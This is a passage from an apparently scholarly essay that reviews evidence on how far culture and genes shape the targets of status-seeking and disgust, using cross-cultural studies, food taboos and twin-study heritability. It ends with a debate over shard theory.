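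Some peoples seem not to want status, or at least not to want anyone to pursue it. According to the anthropologist James Woodburn, a Hadza hunter in Tanzania who had killed a large animal was supposed to return quietly, sit down with the other men and let them notice the blood on his arrow. *Be careful what you wish for* reports that the Navajo and the Zuni, in North America, trust people less if they seem too eager for status, and so keep them out of positions of authority. Its experiments and surveys, with about 1,800 participants, suggest that people in general give less status to those who appear to want it.

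These customs count against the idea that boasting or seeking office is a universal target, but they are much weaker evidence against a general wish for regard. A rule against showing off would be pointless if nobody were tempted to show off, and the quiet hunter's companions may think better of him for his restraint. For a Hadza man, modesty may be part of what the drive targets. It is also possible that Hadza people care less about one another's admiration than Americans do. The customs alone cannot rule this out, because people who do not want status and people who hide their wish for it behave in much the same way.

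### What the list of items leaves open

The survey found much more uniformity than the ethnographies did, perhaps partly because many of its items name a role that people can fill in different ways.

| Item in Buss and colleagues' list | Average rating | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Being a trusted group member | 3.05 | Which group, and what would betray its trust |
| Having a wide range of knowledge | 2.80 | Whether the knowledge is of law, scripture or medicinal plants |
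| Being brave in the face of danger | 2.56 | Which dangers are worth facing |
| Bringing social shame on one's family | −2.61 | What the family would be ashamed of |
| Having bad manners | −2.62 | Which manners are bad |

A student in Zimbabwe and a student in Germany can both rate bad manners −3 while thinking of quite different behaviour. Agreement on shaming one's family is almost guaranteed, because the phrase already implies that others think badly of what happened. Tyre's worry about painting the target around the arrow applies to the survey too. For items like these, agreement shows that people share the general target, but not whether they share the particular ones.

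Other items are much more specific. Getting into a prestigious university, a fairly definite achievement, scored 2.95. This is evidence that a particular target can have wide appeal, but most of the raters were students, who had good reason to think that going to university impresses their peers. Tsimane farmers of the same age might rate it very differently. Witchcraft is also specific, and countries disagreed sharply about it. If countries share only general targets, they should agree less as the items become more specific. To test this, independent judges could score how specific the wording of each of the 240 items is, without seeing the results.

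Research on values gives a reason to expect this pattern. The psychologist Paul Hanel and his colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and Britain for concrete examples of behaviour that expresses values such as equality and helpfulness. The typical examples differed between the countries in several ways, though answers also varied widely within each country. The researchers then gave students examples, including some that only people in another country had produced, and the students could usually tell which value each one expressed. So they seemed to share an understanding of what helpfulness is, even though different acts came to mind.

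This resembles the case of the cricketer and the pious woman more than the survey's high correlations suggest. Each might see the other's achievement as an example of dedication, once somebody had explained it, without wanting it for herself. But Hanel and his colleagues studied what people take a value to mean, not what earns a person status. Students in all three countries might recognise an act as helpful even if people in only one country admired those who did it.

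### A study that could settle the matter

A better study would begin by listing what people admire in each community. Researchers would choose perhaps 20 communities, including villages of farmers and hunter-gatherers, devout towns, and cities, and sample adults of all ages in each. These adults would name people they admire and explain why in their own words. The researchers would turn the answers into specific items, such as "leads the singing at the temple" or "bowls well", and leave out any that only mean "is well thought of".

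After a short explanation of anything unfamiliar, people in each community would then rate how much every item on the combined list, including those from elsewhere, would raise someone's standing in their own community. A separate group of local people would judge what practical difference each item makes to others, such as who eats better or is safer because of it, so that general approval of an item doesn't influence both ratings.

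If communities agreed on which specific items earn status, even items they had never come across, status would have the same specific targets everywhere, and the variety in the ethnographies would mostly reflect what different people have available. If they disagreed on the specific items, but local judgements of benefit predicted local status well in each place, they would share only the general target. If neither held, usefulness would be the wrong description of the general target, and the theory would need replacing. Piety, for example, might earn status in some towns for reasons unrelated to anyone's benefit.

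When people rate what earns regard, they may describe ideals that they ignore in practice. The researchers should therefore also check the ratings against behaviour over several years, as in the test of Tyre's claim.

The Tsimane would be a good people for testing whether the drive for status shifts to new targets as a society changes. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* (Gurven, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2017) describes more than 90 villages with very unequal access to roads, markets and outside influences, and treats this variation as something like a natural experiment. A man who speaks fluent Spanish can deal with traders on his neighbours' behalf, so his skill should earn him more respect in a village near a road than in one that traders rarely reach. Researchers could record what people admired in a remote village before a road arrived and again ten years later. If Spanish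 had become a source of respect, and boys were working at it as hard as their fathers had worked at hunting, the drive's particular target would have changed within a generation while its general target, respect, stayed the same. If the boys still cared mainly about being good hunters after their neighbours had stopped admiring it, the drive would be tied more closely to hunting itself than the view that people share only a general target allows.

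## How far disgust can be moved from its original objects

It is easier to say how far learning can move disgust than the wish for status, because disgust has a more definite starting point. Newborn babies grimace at a bitter taste before anyone has taught them anything. The less an adult's aversions have to do with poison or infection, the more learning must have contributed.

### What disgusts people almost everywhere

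In *Dirt, disgust, and disease. Is hygiene in our genes?*, Curtis and Biran (2001) compared what people in India, West Africa and Europe said disgusted them. The answers differed in detail but fell into a few groups: bodily wastes and fluids, decaying food, certain animals, people who look ill or dirty, and people who behave immorally. Apart from immoral behaviour, most of these can spread infection, and Curtis and Biran argued that disgust evolved to keep people away from disease. In *I see sick people*, Ackerman and Samore also report that beliefs about detecting infection with the senses are largely consistent across cultures.

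Many of the people in such studies have learned about germs at school, so the agreement could partly reflect shared education. Apicella, Rozin and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence from hunter-gatherer and subsistence agricultural populations for the universality of contagion*, therefore worked with two peoples with little formal schooling or Western medicine, the Hadza of Tanzania and the farmers of Tanna, an island in Vanuatu. They studied contagion, the belief that an object passes on some of its properties to whatever it touches. For Western adults, a brief touch is enough, more contact adds little, and the effect lasts as long as they remember the touch.

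Apicella and her colleagues showed 51 Hadza adults picture stories in which a piece of hyena, arrow poison or a man's cough came into contact with a pot of honey or meat broth. They asked whether the person would still eat the food. The Tannese version used yams. In both places most people refused food they normally like, although the contaminating object was no longer there. The participants were responding to drawings, and a hungry person with a real pot of honey might be more willing to eat it. Disgust also isn't needed to explain why someone would refuse honey that has had arrow poison in it.

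When Apicella and colleagues asked the Hadza to name a food that disgusted them, 57% named hyena and 37% named snake. It is unclear why the Hadza avoid hyena, though some say they used to leave their dead for hyenas to eat. This aversion is local, but people everywhere seem to expect contact with something disgusting to spoil food. Disgust can therefore spread to new targets, since anything that has touched a disgusting thing can become disgusting itself. *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* suggests that the ability to imagine contamination is one reason why disgust may be stronger in humans than in other great apes.

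Rotten meat is a doubtful example of a shared trigger for disgust. Traditions of Conflict's *The limits of the proposed 'behavioral immune system'*, a blog post about small-scale societies, uses the anthropologist Frank Marlowe's account of the Hadza to argue that putrid meat is a problem for the disease-avoidance theory. The archaeologist John Speth has collected many reports of Arctic peoples who let meat and fish rot and then ate them with pleasure. Perhaps the smell of decay is an innate cue that people can learn to ignore, or perhaps children learn which kinds of rot are dangerous. Either way, the claim that nearly everyone recoils from rotten meat holds only for people who grew up with fresh or well-preserved meat.

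### Disgust and infection

If disgust evolved to prevent infection, people who feel more of it should be ill less often. In *Pathogen disgust sensitivity protects against infection in a high pathogen environment* (2021), Cepon-Robins, Blackwell and colleagues tested this among the Shuar of Ecuador, many of whom live by hunting and small-scale farming. They asked 75 people from 28 households how disgusting they found various things and measured signs of infection. People who were more easily disgusted had lower levels of markers of bacterial or viral infection. The link with parasitic worms was weaker.

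Households that buy more of their food and have better floors and water may be both healthier and more easily disgusted, so a correlation between disgust and health does not prove that disgust prevents illness. *Disgust Sensitivity Is Not Associated with Health in a Rural Bangladeshi Sample* found no such correlation. However, its introduction cites earlier work by Stevenson and colleagues in which people who were both easily disgusted and inclined to think about how contamination spreads reported fewer recent infections.

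According to The Seattle Times (2021), levels of disgust also varied between Shuar communities and were lower where people depended more on hunting and farming. Blackwell explains in Washington State University's *A healthy sense of disgust can prevent sickness* (2021) that disgust varies with how easily people can avoid things. Squeamishness about mud and blood would be impractical for someone who has to dig in the soil and butcher animals every day.

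Although one study linked a harder life among germs to less disgust, comparisons between countries have suggested the opposite. Skolnick and Dzokoto (2013), in *Disgust and Contamination*, found that 103 students in Ghana, where infectious disease has historically been common, scored higher on disgust than 96 students in the United States, though the two groups found much the same things disgusting. Both results could be right if people weigh the danger of infection against the burden of avoiding it, but unless researchers measure that burden separately, the theory could explain almost any result. *Why do people vary in disgust?*, a 2018 review, concluded that existing data do not support the idea that people adjust their disgust to the amount of disease around them.

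### How children learn what is disgusting

Small children are hard to disgust. In 1986 the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues offered toddlers things that adults would not eat, including a realistic imitation of dog faeces made from peanut butter and strong cheese. About 60% of the children under two ate it, so whatever makes faeces disgusting to nearly every adult evidently does not stop children that young. Fewer ate a whole dried grasshopper, and very few would put human hair in their mouths.

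The idea of contamination seems to come later, though how much later depends on how researchers test for it. In 1984, April Fallon, Rozin and Patricia Pliner told children stories about a drink that something disgusting had fallen into. Most children younger than about seven said they would happily drink it once the object was gone. Michael Siegal and David Share used real objects, such as a cockroach floating in a glass of juice, and found in 1990 that many three-year-olds knew the juice was not fit to drink. Both results may be right, because a child can know that a drink will make them ill without finding it revolting. Siegal, Fadda and Overton argue in *Contamination sensitivity and the development of disease-avoidant behaviour* (2011) that disgust and the knowledge children get from those around them both push children to learn about contamination.

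Parents seem to teach disgust largely through their facial expressions. In a 2010 study, Richard Stevenson and colleagues showed children aged 2 to 16 a range of disgusting things, first alone and then with a parent. Bodily products and spoiled food disgusted children earliest, and reactions to certain animals and to immoral behaviour developed at different ages. Parents of young children showed more disgust in front of them than parents of older children did. Children's reactions to animals, immoral behaviour and contamination also resembled their own parents' reactions, though not necessarily through copying, since parents and children share genes as well as a home.

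The 2018 review also doubted that children set their general level of disgust by copying their parents. This is compatible with Stevenson's results if parents teach children what to find disgusting but have little influence on how easily they are disgusted, a trait that is partly heritable. On that account, two siblings would both learn that pork is unclean, but the more easily disgusted one would react to it more strongly.

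### Foods that people forbid

Food taboos differ widely between cultures, but disgust attaches to some foods more readily than others. *Meat Is Good to Taboo* (2003), by Daniel Fessler and Carlos David Navarrete, compared the taboos of 78 cultures and found that meat is their main target, though it is also among the most prized foods in the world. Meat carries more disease than plants do, and people find animal products more disgusting. Fessler and Navarrete suggest that taboos grow out of individual aversions. One person falls ill after eating an animal and can no longer bear it, people who see her disgust begin to share it, and eventually they come to think that nobody should eat that animal.

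The National Humanities Center's *One Man's Meat* (2011) offers a different explanation of the same pattern. People feel sympathy for animals and guilt about killing them, and forbidding some species helps them feel less responsible for eating the others. This also predicts that taboos should fall on animals, so counting taboos cannot distinguish the two explanations. Knowing which animals people forbid would help. If the reason is infection, taboos should fall mostly on scavengers and animals that eat filth, and if it is guilt, they should fall mostly on animals that people feel close to. Pigs fit both explanations, because they eat rubbish and also remind people of themselves.

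The women of Yasawa Island in Fiji follow some of the best-studied taboos. Most fish there are safe, but large predatory species can build up ciguatera, a toxin that can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. For *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) asked women in three villages about 17 foods. More than 87% said that a pregnant woman must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, all of which can carry toxins. Far fewer called porcupine fish taboo. Parts of it can be extremely poisonous, but it is safe when a skilled cook prepares it. Based on the illnesses women recalled, their chance of fish poisoning was 7% in an ordinary year, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that pregnancy might change women's habits in other ways. But breastfeeding women need more food and say they crave fish, so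 one would not expect their risk to be the lowest without the taboos.

Disgust seems to have little to do with the taboos on eating moray eel and turtle during pregnancy, since both are favourite foods at other times. Many women find the smell of fish disgusting in early pregnancy, but the foods that disgusted a woman then were unrelated to those she later avoided as taboo. Fewer than 5% of women said they had learned any taboo from their own experience. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and others from elders or respected "wise women". Sixty villagers named the same wise woman. The taboos may owe more to the prestige of these women than to disgust.

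Henrich and Henrich also found mistakes that show how an avoidance spreads from one food to another. Some women refused freshwater eels, which are harmless but which villagers see as similar to morays. These women also agreed less with their neighbours about other foods, which suggests that they had received unclear instructions and guessed the rest by analogy. Others refused octopus, and villagers could not agree whether an octopus is a fish. About a fifth refused the meat of land animals. All of them mentioned pigs, and only one also mentioned cows.

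Some taboos seem even less like disgust. Hadza women and boys may not eat certain organs of large animals, which are reserved for men who have earned them, and the penalty is supposed to be illness or death. The taboo protects a privilege, and nobody involved finds the meat revolting. *Food taboos* describes peoples in Papua New Guinea who forbid menstruating women to eat juicy bananas and red forest fruits, partly in the belief that the trees would stop bearing. An analogy between menstruation and red or juicy fruit extends a rule about bodies to plants. Counting every forbidden food as a target of disgust would greatly overestimate how far the drive has moved. A better test is whether people feel sick when they learn after a meal what they ate. Many people raised not to eat pork or dog would, even if they had enjoyed the taste.

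### Acquired tastes and acquired revulsions

Innate aversions can also weaken or reverse. Rozin and Deborah Schiller studied chilli in a Mexican village and reported in 1980 that young children disliked it but came to like it by about the age of six, after years of seeing their families enjoy it. Nobody forced or paid them to eat it. The village's dogs and pigs also ate chilli every day in leftovers but still preferred food without it, so exposure alone does not explain the change. Children also seem to need to be around people who like the food.

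Chilli causes pain, which may be easier to reinterpret than the threat of infection, so strong cheese is a closer comparison. In 2005 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues had volunteers smell a cheesy odour labelled on a screen as either "cheddar cheese" or "body odour". The volunteers found it more pleasant when they thought it was cheese. The nose sends the same signal in both cases, so a learned concept must be altering the reaction. The smell has not stopped being disgusting in general, though, since the same people would still dislike it on a stranger's feet.

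Reversals of disgust tend to be narrow. Rozin followed medical students who spent months dissecting a corpse and found that they became less disgusted by dead bodies and wounds, but not by other disgusting things. The students learned an exception rather than losing the drive, much as a parent gets used to their own baby's nappies.

Beliefs can create new revulsions too. In *Disgust sensitivity and meat consumption*, Fessler and his colleagues (2003) surveyed 945 adults to test whether squeamishness leads people to give up meat on moral grounds. More squeamish people ate more meat, and moral vegetarians were no more easily disgusted than people who avoided meat for other reasons. The researchers concluded that the moral belief comes first and the disgust follows. They questioned people only once, so they could not observe that order directly. A study that followed new vegetarians for several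 years would be better evidence.

Meat may be unusually likely to provoke this kind of disgust. Dolan (2025), in *Disgust toward meat may be a relic of our evolutionary past*, reports research that distinguished disgust, or revulsion at the very idea of eating something, from distaste, a dislike of how it looks, smells or tastes. The research compared the two reactions across different kinds of rejected food and linked disgust with meat. Someone who hates sprouts can usually pick them off the plate and eat the rest, whereas many vegetarians would not eat potatoes that had touched a steak. If this is typical, people can reject any food but feel disgust toward a narrower range of foods.

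### Purity norms and manners

Purity norms forbid many things besides eating certain foods. The anthropologist Richard Shweder describes an "ethics of divinity", in which a person is a spiritual being who must avoid pollution, and acts that degrade the body or soul are wrong even if they hurt no one. Examples include Hindu rules of purity and the laws of Leviticus about food, sex and menstruation. According to *Contamination Appraisals, Pollution Beliefs, and the Role of Cultural Inheritance in Shaping*, disgust and cultural ideas of pollution respond to many of the same things, such as bodily emissions, disease and death, and each influences the other.

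Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested whether people treat disgusting but harmless acts as immoral. They told stories to 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. In one story, a woman cleans her toilet with an old flag. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. To identify moral judgements, the researchers looked at whether people thought someone should stop or punish the act, and whether they thought it would be wrong even in a country where it was customary.

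Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts in the stories as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other people, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral offences, and their judgements depended more on how the story made them feel than on whether they thought the act did harm. Haidt later wrote that social class made a much bigger difference than nationality. So two people in one city may share an aversion to eating dogs but disagree over whether to forbid it. Cultures seem to differ more in the moral judgements people base on disgust than in what disgusts them, at least for these stories, which the researchers chose because they would offend people on both continents.

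The differences may also reflect beliefs about harm. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues had already made this point about earlier research in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, where people thought it wrong for a widow to eat fish. Americans saw this as an arbitrary custom, but townspeople thought it caused harm, because they believed that fish arouses sexual desire, which would lead the widow to offend her dead husband's spirit. Kurt Gray and other psychologists have since argued that people who condemn "harmless" acts usually suspect some harm, even when the story says there was none. Haidt and colleagues did ask about harm, but people may sense a danger without being able to say what it is.

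The philosopher Shaun Nichols has argued that disgust also affects which rules survive. In a 2002 paper, he took the rules from Erasmus's 1530 manual of manners for boys and had people judge which ones forbade something disgusting and which were still in force. Rules against disgusting acts, such as those about spitting and wiping one's nose, had survived better than the others. If he is right, a culture can adopt almost any rule for a while but will tend to keep those that innate reactions support.

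The judges lived centuries after Erasmus, however, and the rules that survived may have shaped what disgusted them. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that Europeans became more easily disgusted as their manners grew stricter. If so, we may find wiping one's nose on a sleeve revolting because the rule against it survived, rather than the reverse. A fairer test would classify the rules by how likely each act is to spread infection, or by the reactions of people whose manners do not descend from Europe's.

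Nichols found that people treat rules against disgusting acts as more than etiquette. They tended to say that it would be wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his glass of water and then drink it, even if the host allowed it. They were more relaxed about other breaches of table manners.

### Whether moral disgust is the same drive

Spitting at the table unsurprisingly disgusts people, since spit is a bodily fluid. It would be more surprising if cheating or cruelty triggered the same drive. People call both disgusting, but the word alone is poor evidence of a shared drive if, as Barrett argues, people learn their emotional categories.

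In 2009, Hanah Chapman and colleagues found that the levator labii, a muscle that raises the upper lip and wrinkles the nose, became active both when volunteers drank unpleasant liquids and when they looked at pictures of things like faeces and wounds. Volunteers then played a game in which another player proposed how to divide ten dollars between them, and the volunteer could accept the split or leave both players with nothing. The more unfair the offer, the more active the muscle was, and the more closely volunteers said their feelings matched a picture of a disgusted face.

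The psychologists Edward Royzman and Robert Kurzban replied that the same muscle can move when people are angry, so the experiment cannot show which emotion the players felt. They suspected that much talk of moral disgust is metaphor. Royzman and other colleagues later studied violations of purity that carried no risk of infection, such as insults to something sacred, and reported in 2014 that people mostly felt anger. This matters because earlier examples of impure acts had often involved corpses, raw meat or sex, and most of the disgust seems to disappear when these bodily elements are removed.

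In 2024, Xianyang Gan, Benjamin Becker and colleagues trained a computer model to estimate from brain scans how disgusted people felt when they looked at disgusting pictures. The model also worked for unpleasant tastes and, in a group of 43 people, for unfair offers of money. It predicted disgust better than it predicted fear or bad feelings in general, which suggests that it detects more than unpleasantness. But unfair offers are a narrow test of morality, because the person judging the offer is also losing money.

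Another line of research asked whether triggering disgust makes people judge others more harshly. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that at least some students gave harsher answers to moral questions near a foul smell or at a filthy desk. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues reported the same for people who had just drunk something bitter. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies in 2015, they found a very small average effect, which vanished when they allowed for the likelihood that failed experiments go unpublished. Smells and tastes had seemed the most promising method, but 11 laboratories repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 people and found no meaningful effect.

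These failures are good evidence that a passing feeling of disgust does not change people's moral opinions, but they provide little evidence about whether wrongdoing can trigger disgust. The two effects can be separate, just as someone can be afraid of both dogs and exams without a barking dog making her more worried about an exam.

Contagion might be a better guide to moral disgust, because contamination by touch is typical of disgust and not of anger. In the 1980s Rozin and his colleagues found that many Americans did not want to wear a freshly washed jumper if a person they despised had once worn it. Since washing would have removed any germs, they seemed to be reacting as if the person's wickedness had passed into the jumper, which looks like disgust with a moral target. But people also like to own things that somebody they admire has worn, so the effect may come from a broader belief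 that objects carry something of their owners.

People may also have social reasons to say they are disgusted. Tom Kupfer and Roger Giner-Sorolla found in 2017 that observers tend to think an angry person is defending her own interests, while a disgusted person is objecting on principle. Someone who wants to seem principled could therefore call a rival's conduct disgusting without feeling sick.

### The limits on what can become disgusting

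The evidence suggests that disgust can have many targets, but that most are bodies, what comes out of them, animals, and things that have touched any of these. Within that range, culture determines whether people refuse pork or dog, whether they relish rotten fish, and whether they punish someone who breaks the rule or merely think him odd. Someone who knew only about the drive could predict that a newly discovered people would have rules about meat, corpses and sex, but not which meat they would refuse. Toddlers' indifference to imitation faeces suggests that even the most typical targets of disgust have to be learned, though nearly everybody happens to learn them.

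Disgust probably doesn't extend to unfairness and dishonesty most of the time. People call them disgusting and sometimes make the matching facial expression, but there is little evidence that they feel the same urge to avoid contamination. Violations of sexual rules are harder to classify. Many people feel sick at the thought of sex with a sibling, and the cue seems to be having grown up together rather than a sign of disease. The psychologists Joshua Tybur, Debra Lieberman and Vladas Griskevicius proposed in 2009 that disgust has separate branches for infection, sex and morality, each with its own function. If they are right, some cases that look like one drive moving to new targets actually involve several drives.

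A convincing counterexample would be a community that gagged at something with no link to bodies, animals or dirt, such as a colour or a musical scale, and refused food that had been near it. Researchers would need to see people refuse the food, not just hear them say they were disgusted. To test moral disgust, they could have people watch a stranger either cheat someone out of money or cough into his hand, then offer them a wrapped sweet he had been holding. Other people would watch him do something that made them equally angry but was not dishonest, such as jeering at their team. If people left the cheat's sweet uneaten about as often as the cougher's, and much more often than the jeering man's, it would be hard to keep calling moral disgust a metaphor.

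## Why people raised in the same culture end up with different targets

Two sisters may both learn that a hair in the soup is disgusting, yet one leaves the table while the other picks it out and keeps eating. Their brother may love cricket while neither sister sees the point of it. All three grew up in the same culture, so these differences must come from the strength of their drives, their separate experiences or chance. Comparing twins can partly separate these causes.

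### How twin studies divide variation

Identical twins inherit virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary from person to person. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. Researchers compare how closely the two kinds of twins resemble each other, and use the comparison to divide the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. The first, heritability or h², is associated with genetic differences. The second, c², is associated with surroundings that make twins in one home alike, such as their parents' income. The third, e², covers everything else, including experiences only one twin had.

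If identical twins are alike only because of their genes and their common home, the correlation between them, rMZ, equals h² + c². Fraternal twins have a common home but only half the genetic resemblance, so their correlation, rDZ, equals ½h² + c². (MZ and DZ stand for monozygotic and dizygotic, meaning from one egg and from two.) Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves ½h², and the rest follows:

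h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose researchers ask twins how much they want to be admired, and the answers correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Then h² is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, c² is 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05, and e² is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. In this imaginary population, 40% of the differences in how much people want to be admired are associated with genetic differences, 5% with the home and 55% with everything else.

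These figures describe differences between people, not how any one person came to be the way they are. Genes build legs, but the heritability of having two legs is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost a leg through accident or illness. Likewise, a drive that everyone inherited at the same strength would have zero heritability.

The formulas also assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. If this is wrong, h² comes out too high. Another assumption is that people do not choose partners who are similar to them. Churchgoers tend to marry churchgoers, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically, so for religious attitudes h² may come out too low and c² too high. According to the blog essay *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, what parents pass on by example can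 look the same in family data as what they pass on in their genes, unless researchers also have data on separated families, such as those with adopted children.

Heritability is not fixed either. Estimates of the heritability of trust in other people range from almost nothing to 57%, according to *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, perhaps because the studies differed in their questionnaires, samples and cultures.

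### Values, disgust and faces

Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed every published twin study of personal values. It sorted the values into four groups that form two opposing pairs: concern for others versus one's own success, and openness to change versus tradition and security. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but typical heritability may be lower than this range suggests because it excludes the nonsignificant estimates. The home generally mattered less than genes, while experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value.

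Children resemble their parents in their values, but in a sample of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, most of that resemblance came from shared genes. This counts against the view that children simply absorb what their parents care about. It fits better with the view of Byrnes, who expects children to take their norms from whichever people matter to them, who may be older children at school.

The pattern is similar for the strength of disgust. Tybur and colleagues' *Why do people vary in disgust?* describes a study of female Finnish twins in which sensitivity to signs of infection correlated at 0.49 for 131 identical pairs and 0.23 for 100 fraternal pairs. The formulas give h² = 0.52, c² = −0.03 and e² = 0.51. A share cannot be negative, and in the researchers' statistical model genes accounted for 50% of the variation, the home for none and everything else for 50%. But the samples are small.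 On a rough calculation, sampling error could have produced these correlations if the true heritability were anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 1, or if the home accounted for a third of the variation.

In an earlier study, Paul Rozin and a colleague asked 38 identical and 34 fraternal pairs of twins whether they would eat things such as a cookie that had fallen on the ground. The identical twins' answers were not significantly more alike than the fraternal twins', and the researchers concluded that family mattered far more than heredity. Tybur and colleagues calculate that, if disgust is about as heritable as neuroticism, a study that small had less than an 18% chance of detecting the genetic effect. They also point out that the Finnish result concerns only how intensely people feel disgust, not which things disgust them.

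In *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes* (2015), Germine, Russell and colleagues tested why people disagree about which faces are beautiful. According to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015), the team tested more than 35,000 volunteers online, then had 547 identical and 214 fraternal twin pairs rate 200 faces. Two people chosen at random shared only about half of their preferences. Even identical twins differed a great deal, and neither genes nor the family home had much influence. Jeremy Wilmer, who led the project with Laura Germine, suggested friendships, a first boyfriend or girlfriend, or social media as possible causes, but the team had not identified which experiences mattered.

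People also disagree about which faces look trustworthy or dominant. The review *Understanding trait impressions from faces* attributes these disagreements mainly to experiences that twins do not share. If personal experience affects whom people trust on sight, it might also affect whose approval they seek, though the twin studies did not test this.

Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalyzed data from Germine's team, which also included ratings of abstract images and scenes. Across the three kinds of picture, the ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.64 on average, those of fraternal twins at 0.60 and those of unrelated people at 0.54. So genes made only a small difference to how closely two people's ratings agreed. They had more effect on how closely people's taste matched everyone else's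 and how high their ratings were overall, accounting for 26% to 41% of the variation in these measures. Genes had no detectable effect, however, on how typical a person's taste in abstract images was.

Genes seem to influence some particular targets of sexual attraction and not others. In *Evidence for Genetic Variation in Human Mate Preferences*, Verweij, Burri and Zietsch (2012) asked twins to choose between physical features in a partner, such as height, hair colour and facial hair. Heritability ranged from zero for some preferences to 57% for others. For sexual attraction, then, we can't say that genes set only how strongly people respond and experience alone sets what they respond to. The strength of people's feelings is also hard to judge from their ratings, since some people may just use the top of a scale more freely.

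### Miller's case against shard theory

Miller regards the heritability of values as strong evidence against shard theory, which holds that people build their values out of simple innate rewards. As he reads Pope and Turner, everyone starts with the same few crude rewards, and family, culture and the media produce all the differences between adults. In a 2022 essay he cited a meta-analysis of 2,748 twin papers covering 17,804 traits, in which heritability averaged 0.49 and the family home typically had a negligible effect. Some of the heritable traits he mentions are abstract, such as political and religious attitudes.

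He also argued that changes in heritability with age count against the theory. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, but genetic influence should fade with age if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience then took over.

Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a blank-slate view. His rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory concerns how genes can influence values, not how much they do. Reward circuits can differ between individuals. Breeders could not have produced tame foxes unless the foxes' reward circuits had differed. These circuits also keep working throughout life. An artificial learner starts out behaving randomly, and its behaviour reflects its reward function more and more as training continues.

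Byrnes also found Miller's reading odd and explained the rise with age in a similar way. He imagined a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who hears none during a sheltered childhood. By adulthood she has met many more people and arguments, so she is much more likely to have come across ideas that suit her. Her genes influence her politics partly through the ideas she finds and keeps returning to.

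Pope replied that the theory does not strongly predict any level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. This answers the argument from heritability, but it also means that twin studies can do little to support the theory.

Miller also disputed the claim that genes cannot reach learned concepts. Genes build spines and retinas without being able to scan the finished organ, he said, so the same limitation cannot stop them from building a fear of death. Pope answered that the difficulty is the grounding problem, which does not arise for a spine. Miller then argued that genes can rely on regular features of the world. Lungs need air at a certain pressure to grow properly, but we would not say that they learn their structure from the atmosphere. That may be a good model for concepts that every child forms because every child meets falling objects and other people,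 but it is a poor model for concepts like cricket, which only some children encounter.

Byrnes thinks part of the disagreement is about the word "values". He likes chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and says he could list 5,000 more things he likes. Clearly no one has a separate gene for each. Genes for taste probably help explain why he likes chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would have made him like the river a bit more. He guesses that describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

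### What studies inside one culture leave out

A commenter on Miller's essay objected that researchers almost always recruit their twins from a single culture. Such studies can help explain why one villager prays more than her neighbour, but not why people in the village pray at all.

Suppose researchers score how much each person wants to pray in the two villages from the earlier calculation, which approve of different things. The average is 2 in village A and 8 in village B. Within each village the variance is 1, half of it genetic and half from experiences that twins do not share, so a study of either village finds a heritability of 50% and no effect of the home. If researchers combine equal numbers from both villages, each village's average lies 3 points from the overall average, which adds 3² = 9 to the variance and brings the total to 10. Twins in a pair come from the same village,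 so this extra variance makes both identical and fraternal twins look very alike.

| Twins recruited from | rMZ | rDZ | h² | c² | e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One village | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Both villages | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The villagers' genes haven't changed, but heritability has fallen from 50% to 5%. If the villages differ only in what they approve of, swapping all their babies at birth would swap the villages' averages. Miller is right that the family home explains little of the variation within most samples, but we can't infer from this how much culture matters.

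Real countries differ much less than these villages do, at least in the values that surveys measure. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three sets of survey data covering students and teachers in 67 countries, people in 19 European countries, and representative samples in 62 countries, about 169,000 people in all. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, the language group accounted for 7% to 17% of the variation in each kind of value. Culture makes a similarly small difference to first impressions. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, based on more than 2.5 million ratings of faces, found that country and region accounted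 for 5% or less of the variation in ratings of every trait, though the sample included few people from Africa or Asia.

These surveys mostly ask about general targets. The cricketer and the pious woman might both say that achievement matters a great deal to them, and their answers would count as agreement. Social norms and attitudes tend to differ more between cultures than values do, and religion is among the things that differ most, as we would expect if cultures vary mainly in their particular targets.

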